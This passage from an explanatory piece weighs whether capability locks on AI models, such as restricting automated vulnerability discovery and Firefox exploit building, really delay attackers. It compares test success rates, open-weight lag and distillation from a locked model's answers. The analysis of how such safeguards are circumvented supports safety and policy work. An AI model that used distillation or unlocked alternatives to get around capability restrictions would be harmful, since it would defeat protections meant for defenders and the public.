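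### When another model will do

A lock delays an attacker only until someone else offers the same capability without a lock. A provider can partly check this by comparing the locked model with models already available. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model looks for flaws in open-source software and tries to turn them into attacks. Mythos 5.1 made some progress in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so restricting the search for flaws would have withheld almost nothing beyond what Opus 5 could already do. Anthropic lets all users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, as it does with Opus 5.

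The gap was much larger in a test of building complete attacks on the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131, so a lock on Mythos 5.1 would withhold ability that Opus 5 lacks. However, these tests measured underlying ability with the safeguards off, and they compared models from only one company, while an attacker can choose from every company's models.

Open-weight models make this condition hardest to meet, because developers can't add a lock to copies that people have already downloaded. If an open model matches the locked capability $L$ months after the locked model appears, the lock can delay a determined user by at most $L$ months. $L$ is the lag for that particular capability, which an average lag across general tests could overstate or understate. For example, an open model might be close to the best in programming but far behind in virology,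 especially if its developer filtered the training data.

The locked model can also shorten the delay, because another developer could train a model on its answers (distillation) and copy some of the capability without seeing the weights. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 also screen for distillation attempts. Approved users are a greater concern because they receive answers that the lock withholds from everyone else, and enough of those answers could be used to train an unlocked model.

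A temporary lock can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time well. OpenAI says it is expanding Daybreak so that trusted defenders have advanced tools before attackers deploy similar ones at scale. A company that repairs a security flaw during the delay is safe from that flaw whatever models come out later. In biology, a delay of a few months would probably achieve less, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than installing a software update. The provider has little control over how long the delay lasts, because that depends on what other developers release.
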